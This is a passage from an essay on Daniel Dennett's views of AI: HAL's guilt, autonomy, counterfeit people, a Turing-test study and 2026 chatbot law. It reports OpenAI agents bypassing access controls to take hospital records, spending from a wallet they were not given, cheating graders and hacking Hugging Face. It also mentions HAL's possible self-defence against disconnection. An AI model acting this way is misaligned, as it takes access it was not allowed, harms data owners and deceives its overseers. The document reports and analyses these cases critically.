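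Dennett compared HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. He thought that Deep Blue had beliefs and purposes of a limited kind, and that it deserved the credit for the win rather than its programmers. But it could not examine or criticise its own ways of thinking. Dennett held, as he had in his 1976 account of persons, that moral responsibility requires this capacity for self-criticism. The film gives HAL that capacity, so HAL could be guilty.

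Dennett then went through the excuses that a court would allow a person:

- **Insanity.** HAL might have had something like an emotional breakdown under the strain of the mission.
- **Brainwashing.** Training can leave an agent unable to think for itself, meaning that new evidence and argument no longer move it.
- **Duress.** HAL expected the astronaut Dave to disconnect it. Dennett thought disconnection would be assault rather than murder, because Dave could put the memory modules back. But HAL might not have known that, and might have a claim of self-defence.

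In the same chapter he remarked that manufacturers could copy a finished HAL by the thousand, as easily as compact discs, but he did not treat this as an excuse for HAL. By 2019 the ease of copying had become his main reason for denying that a robot could be a responsible party. The two positions conflict less if we separate guilt from reliability. It is risky to lend money to a dying man with nothing left to lose, but he is still a murderer if he kills someone. The contract argument gives good reason not to rely on a robot's word, but it doesn't show that a robot could never be to blame.

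### Can people withhold agency when it pays?

At the Brooklyn debate Chalmers called Dennett's plan "a beautiful vision" but doubted it was realistic. Dennett wanted AI to work like a map application, which shows the route and leaves the driving to the person. Chalmers pointed out that Tesla had already added a button that made the car follow the route by itself on motorways. He expected the same to happen wherever speed is an advantage. He thought a military system that begins by advising a soldier on targets would end up firing the weapon once a serious war made the delay a disadvantage, and he expected similar pressure in stock markets. When he asked people at the West Point military academy whether the armed forces should try to prevent superintelligence, they said no, because American superintelligence was better than Chinese superintelligence.

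Dennett replied that there are degrees of autonomy, and that nobody wants a car autonomous enough to argue about where it is going. He took full autonomy to mean free will. Chalmers thought a system could cause trouble with much less than that, if it had a wide range of goals and the power to achieve them, whether or not it was free or conscious. Dennett did not say how anyone would resist the incentives. If Chalmers was right that people would give in to them, he said, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed".

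Russell also pressed this weak point in the question he sent to the debate. He asked whether there was a middle ground between conscious entities and tools, such as an unconscious program that pursues explicit goals in the real world as competently as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go. Dennett agreed that there was, and added that even testing hypotheses before acting on them need not be conscious. This concession leaves a gap in his plan, because a ban on conscious machines would not cover such an agent, even though it does far more than advise and cannot answer for its actions as a colleague would.

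Finally, he answered that autonomous agents were a long way off. He said Watson amounted to a fraction of one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI. Turning it into an autonomous agent would take "many person-centuries of work", and he said nobody knew how to do it. He said he was "not deathly afraid right now", because he thought people who expected such agents soon were wrong.

Four years later Dennett signed a stronger warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The statement is a single sentence and does not describe how extinction would come about, so he could sign it without accepting that machines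 would seize power. His signature does imply that he thought AI posed some threat on that scale.

### What agents have done since 2025

Dennett's forecast about agents was wrong. Companies were selling such agents within seven years of the debate, and Anthropic reported that its latest model had helped its engineers finish software migrations they could not otherwise have attempted. "Person-centuries" may still be a fair measure of the labour, since a thousand engineers put in ten person-centuries every year, but it was a poor guide to the date. Dennett was also wrong about the method. In 1997 he had bet on years of embodied learning, with Cog as the most likely ancestor of a future HAL. Developers instead took language models and rewarded them for completing tasks.

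The Remote Labor Index roughly measures how much paid work agents can do, by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Ordinary office work remains harder for agents than you would expect from that score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Companies deploy agents even though they still fail often. Chalmers was right about the incentives, and Dennett was right that people would hand over work before the machines could do it reliably.

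In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it would publish cases in which its models had acted against their developers' wishes. It had published 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

In one case, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records, although its written reasoning had included several questions about whether this was ethical. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. Its reasoning had included doubts about whether it had permission, followed by the justification that the funds were "effectively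 abandoned".

These agents were skilled enough to defeat access controls and could state the objection to what they were doing, but they did it anyway, so "clueless" is the wrong word for them. Dennett's 1997 account of HAL fits them better than his 2015 essay does. A person who talks himself into believing that someone else's wallet is abandoned is a thief. By the 1997 test, the agent that reasoned this way comes closer to a guilty mind than Deep Blue ever did, provided that its written reasoning reflects what actually drove it. It might also have HAL's excuse of bad training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argued that in the Hugging Face case the automated programs grading OpenAI's agents had probably rewarded cheating whenever they failed to detect it. In the debate, Dennett had warned that if developers let AI systems evolve and learn from the bottom up, people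 would not control how much autonomy the systems had.

These cases also count against his ranking of the dangers. He feared that people would give authority away, but nobody gave these agents the wallet or the hospital records. The agents took what they needed, which is a very small version of what the people he teased in 2015 feared. People still made this possible by connecting the agents to the internet and leaving much of the checking to other AI systems. One of those systems, a grader, tried to upload fraudulent reports itself in October.

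The Hugging Face agents were running in internal tests, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. Their behavior is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave for customers. But agents also misbehave outside laboratories, and other companies' agents do too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and says that most probably happened in real use.

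OpenAI responded by cutting its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and by monitoring more of what they do. So developers can withhold some agency, at least after an embarrassment and when they give up little by doing so. Chalmers asked whether they would do so for a profitable product if a rival were ready to sell the same thing, and these measures don't settle that.

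### The dispute over model welfare

Dennett's rule that tools should have no feelings to hurt now bears on company policy. Anthropic says it is unsure whether its model Claude is a moral patient, something whose interests count morally, but it thinks the possibility is serious enough to justify caution. In February 2026 it held a "retirement interview" with an old model, Claude Opus 3, to ask about its preferences, and then gave it a blog. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, considers this approach dangerous, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported that he was still arguing against it in December.

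Suleyman makes several arguments, some of which Dennett would probably have accepted. One is that Anthropic reasons in a circle, because it trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, so Claude expressing the same uncertainty is no evidence of an inner life. This is a good objection to relying on what the model says about itself, though Anthropic could be unsure for other reasons. Suleyman also complains that the company trains Claude to imitate human traits and act like a friend or colleague, which is close to Dennett's charge of false advertising. He also claims that a system trained to believe it has rights will be harder to control. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about behaviour, and the difficulty would be just as great if the system really did have rights.

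They disagree about whether consciousness requires biology. Suleyman thinks it very likely arises only in living things, which have to keep themselves alive. Dennett rejected any such requirement in principle. In the HAL chapter he wrote that a manufactured being with all the capabilities and dispositions of a real person should have the same moral standing, even if programmers had invented its past. So he could not have called Anthropic's question absurd. He could only have said that a company should avoid building anything that raises it, which is little help to a developer that cannot tell whether it already has.

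## His call to outlaw counterfeit people

In his essay *The Problem of Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic in May 2023, Dennett argued that it should be a crime to make an AI system that can pass for a human being. He called such systems "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". That year he told Tufts Now that he was giving the subject almost all his energy. He also said he would be grateful to anyone who could show he was wrong, and several philosophers tried to do so.

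### From false coins to false people

Dennett argued that societies have always punished counterfeiters harshly because forged money undermines the trust on which society depends. It also harms people who never handle a forgery, since a shopkeeper who has taken a few bad notes may start refusing good ones. He thought counterfeit people would damage trust between people in the same way.

They can do so because people readily take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly. Dennett thought this habit "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". It did little harm while only people talked sensibly.

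Dennett thought that learning to spot counterfeit people would not fully solve the problem, because people would then have to check everyone they dealt with. He made this point in The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), telling the interviewer over Zoom that the face on the screen might be "a fake Dennett".

Dennett also argued that counterfeit people threaten democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. Anyone who controls many counterfeit people can hold voters' attention, play on their fears, and talk them into policies and beliefs that make them easier to manipulate next time. Other voters will give up trying to tell what is true and stop paying attention, and neither group will be giving informed consent.

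### Why this needs no superintelligence

The Spectator's interviewer also asked about the fear that a conscious AI would take over the world and enslave people. Dennett answered "Yawn!" A counterfeit person only has to be good at holding someone's attention, which doesn't require general intelligence. Dennett thought evolution could produce that skill without anyone designing it.

Evolution requires copying, variation and selection. Software meets the first two conditions because it copies almost perfectly and changes fast. For the third, suppose a company tries a hundred versions of a companion chatbot, keeps the ten that users talk to longest, makes variations on those, and repeats this every week. After a year, the surviving versions will be very good at whatever keeps people talking, which might be useful advice but might also be flattery or alarm. Nobody at the company has to want a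 manipulative product, and the chatbot doesn't have to understand what it is doing, so this is another case of competence without comprehension.

Dennett drew on Darwin's point that people domesticate a species by controlling its reproduction. Rats, bedbugs and pigeons have adapted to living around people without being controlled in this way, and feral pigs have escaped that control. He told Tufts Now that software that reproduces outside human control had already arrived, "today, not next week". He also cited the writer Susan Blackmore's idea of "tremes", pieces of culture that machines copy from one another with no human mind in between.

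Dennett was premature by Darwin's criterion. In 2023 companies still decided which of the leading models to train, copy and withdraw, so those models were more like livestock than like rats. But companies select for what makes them money, and a chatbot that holds users' attention can do that whether or not it does them any good. The selection argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the companies than as a warning about models escaping human control.

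### The proposal

Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reprinted much of the essay for philosophers to discuss, including most of what Dennett wanted done:

- **A ban.** It would cover making counterfeit people and also "passing along" counterfeits that someone else had made, much as it is a crime to spend a note you know is forged.
- **Watermarks.** His model was the EURion Constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that makes scanners and photocopiers refuse to copy them. He thought computer scientists could put a nearly indelible equivalent into the output of AI systems.
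- **Help from device makers.** Phones, computers and televisions would carry software that detects the watermark and interrupts the message with a warning.
- **Strict liability.** AI companies would answer for any misuse of their products, and of the products of their products, without anyone having to prove negligence or bad intent.
- **Severe punishment.** He wanted "horrific penalties" for people who disable watermarks or pass along material stripped of them. He opposed capital punishment, but he wanted executives and technicians at AI companies to risk spending the rest of their lives in prison.

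The comparison with banknotes fails in an important way. Real banknotes carry the mark, and a forger who wants a faithful copy has to scan it, so the scanner detects the pattern and blocks the copy. Dennett's watermark would be on the fake, and the forger would have every reason to remove it.

A watermark is easiest to remove from text, which is all a counterfeit person needs. Rewriting the sentences weakens or erases a mark hidden in the choice of words. A forger can also download a model and run it without a watermark. Dennett admitted that the system would not be foolproof, but he expected that almost no one would find it worth beating, which seems too optimistic for text.

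A scheme closer to the banknote would mark genuine photographs and recordings at the moment a device makes them. California may be moving that way, since it has placed new duties on the makers of recording devices and on large online platforms, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). But this approach would do little about a counterfeit person who only writes, because written messages don't come from a recording device.

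### Is the target deception or humanlike AI?

Crispin Sartwell, a philosopher who attacked the essay on Twitter, complained that Dennett had never defined a counterfeit person. In Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024), he recalls asking whether the term covered his cat, his Roomba or video game characters. He also joked that the novelist Martin Amis was relieved to have died before anyone could prosecute him for creating counterfeit persons. Dennett emailed to say that Sartwell was misrepresenting him and looked "silly and needy", but offered no definition. Dennett also suggested more than once that Sartwell was a chatbot. He presumably meant this as an insult, but it was also a small example of his prediction that real people would be suspected of being fake.

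Dennett could have given a better answer from his essay, which described counterfeit people as ones "who can pass for real" in digital settings. On this reading, the offence is deception. Novelists are safe because their readers know the characters are made up, and a chatbot that introduces itself as a machine is not a counterfeit person, however human it sounds.

But much of his argument applies to that chatbot too. If even experts can't help treating a good talker as a person, telling people that it is a machine may not protect them much. A chatbot that people know is a chatbot can still hold their attention, exploit their anxieties and serve its owner's interests. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), from a Tennessee state commission, describes reported cases in which chatbot users became delusional, grew emotionally attached, cut themselves off from others or harmed themselves, though most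 of them presumably knew they were talking to a machine.

Dennett's proposal therefore addresses only one of his two concerns. With a watermark, people can tell that they are dealing with a machine, but the machine can still use the chatty voice and shows of sympathy that he had earlier called false advertising.

The philosopher John Danaher doubts that resemblance to people is the main problem. In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he argues that many kinds of AI can threaten freedom and agency. For example, the software that selects posts for a social media feed can steer people's attention without a face or a voice. He is right that Dennett's ban wouldn't stop this kind of manipulation. But a feed can't answer objections or pretend to be a friend, and a law against one kind of fraud is worth having even if it doesn't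 stop other kinds.

Danaher also defends Dennett against the charge that the intentional stance leaves him no way to call an AI person fake. He replies in part that much of the worry would remain even if AI people were equivalent to human ones in every important respect. Powerful actors could still command armies of them, on a larger scale and with more control than is possible with human followers. This reply is probably the strongest form of Dennett's political argument, because it doesn't depend on settling what a person is.

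Danaher also wonders whether so many academics fear generative AI because it would erode the advantage that highly educated people enjoy, since some early studies found that it helped less skilled workers most. He presents this as speculation and accepts that it does not answer the fears about manipulation. The motive also fits Dennett poorly, since he was 81 and had already retired, and having it would not show that he was wrong.

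### Does trust break so easily?

In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, disputes its history of money. He argues that counterfeiting mainly harmed the sovereign, who needed to control the currency in which he collected taxes and paid his debts. Forged money could even help trade when good coins were scarce. The death penalty for forgery disappeared in the nineteenth century as power passed to parliaments, which Schliesser takes as a sign that a pluralist society can tolerate some counterfeiting.

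Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, distinguished two crimes that rulers used to punish with equal severity: passing off cheap metal as gold, which destroyed confidence in coins, and making good coins outside the royal mint, which cost the king his fee. Dennett's comparison depends only on the first, so Schliesser's history weakens the claim about why rulers hanged forgers more than it weakens the analogy.

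Schliesser's objection about democracy is stronger. He denies that existing democracies rest on informed consent, which he thinks is probably impossible in a large society where knowledge is so specialised. In his view, parties, newspapers, interest groups and civil servants make up for what voters don't know. If he is right, counterfeit people could not bring down a democracy just by misleading voters. They would also have to corrupt these institutions, which have defences. Politicians still vote in person, and banks and governments have fought identity thieves for years with passwords, identity cards and two-step logins.

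Dennett wants legislation, but he also fears overreaction. If the fakes become good enough, the obvious defence is to make everyone prove who they are, and he warns that this could produce a surveillance society. His plan avoids this problem by marking the machines instead of checking people's identities. If the marks fail, the demand for identity checks will probably grow.

### The 2025 Turing test

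Dennett's argument starts from the claim that machines can pass for people. Jones and Bergen (2025) tested this claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* and discussed his warning in their conclusions. They recruited 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes and on any subject, then had to decide which was the human. The final analysis included 1,023 rounds.

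The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some models also received a "persona", with instructions to write like an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The researchers included the 1960s program ELIZA for comparison. If interrogators guessed at random, they would judge the AI system to be human 50 percent of the time.

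| AI system | Rounds in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

This is much stronger evidence than the Loebner Prize ever produced, because it comes from a randomised, controlled experiment with more than a thousand rounds. The 73 percent also means that interrogators mistook the real person for the machine in nearly three rounds out of four. They had to call one of the two a machine, so the figure overstates how often people would doubt a stranger in ordinary life. But it shows how a good fake can discredit a real person, which is the damage to trust that Dennett predicted.

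He also seems to have been right that expertise offers little protection. Participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, did not do consistently better. However, the study did not specifically recruit experts, and some methods of questioning worked well. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see the reaction, or used a stock phrase for making a model ignore its instructions, but few tried either. They made small talk in 61 percent of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Dennett had defended the Turing test on the condition that judges use it well, and most of these judges did not. Trained questioners, such as the operators he wanted to license, might catch many more fakes.

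The results also support Dennett's complaint that Turing's test rewards deception. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so a model that knows a great deal does better by hiding its knowledge. The models were told to do this as part of their persona.

We can learn less from the experiment about the later steps in his argument. Jones and Bergen measured whether people could identify the machine. They didn't measure whether it could change people's minds or whether people trusted others less afterwards. Participants also spent only five minutes with a stranger, with nothing at stake, which is very different from a friendship or an election campaign.

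Jones and Bergen's study also raises a problem for any ban on making counterfeit people. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, because the researchers added instructions. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI or the researchers made the counterfeit. Jones and Bergen see no real difference, because the developers could train a model to behave that way by default. A criminal court, however, would need to know who did what. Strict liability would make this easier for victims, who could hold the company responsible for what its customers did with the model.

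### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know from the first exchange that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this exception is narrow and depends on what an average, reasonably well-informed and observant person would realise.

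Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. This is close to Dennett's watermark, but the European Commission's *Article 50* is more cautious, requiring the marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". The same article also addresses the joke about novelists. Professional users must disclose deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic), but in an evidently artistic or satirical work they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it.

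Article 50 does not ban passing counterfeits along. The AI Act does not apply to private individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media, unless they regularly earn money from it. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act bans some practices outright, and the EU recently added two more. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that since 2 December the Act has prohibited "nudification" apps and systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. So legislators are willing to ban a type of machine when they consider its output harmful enough, but they have not done so for machines that pass for human.

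California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, comes closer to Dennett's definition. Under the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, an operator must give clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. According to the California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They have to show that the operator broke a rule, whereas Dennett would have made the company pay for the harm even if it had followed every rule.

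In September 2026 California enacted protections for children that go beyond disclosure. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a new law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. It is meant to protect children even from a companion that is open about being a machine, which a watermark could not do. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Those penalties depended on fault, whereas Dennett wanted liability regardless of fault.

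Neither Article 50 nor California's chatbot laws threaten executives with prison, but a Tennessee bill proposed a penalty that severe. The National Law Review reports that State Senator Becky Massey introduced the bill in December 2025, and that it would have made knowingly training AI to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms" a Class A felony. The bill went further than Dennett's definition, because training a chatbot could have been a felony even if the chatbot identified itself as a machine in every message. The National Law Review objected that the bill would criminalise core features of virtually every major chatbot. Legislators then replaced the felony with a study. FastDemocracy records that the bill became law in that form in May 2026, with a report due by 31 January 2027.
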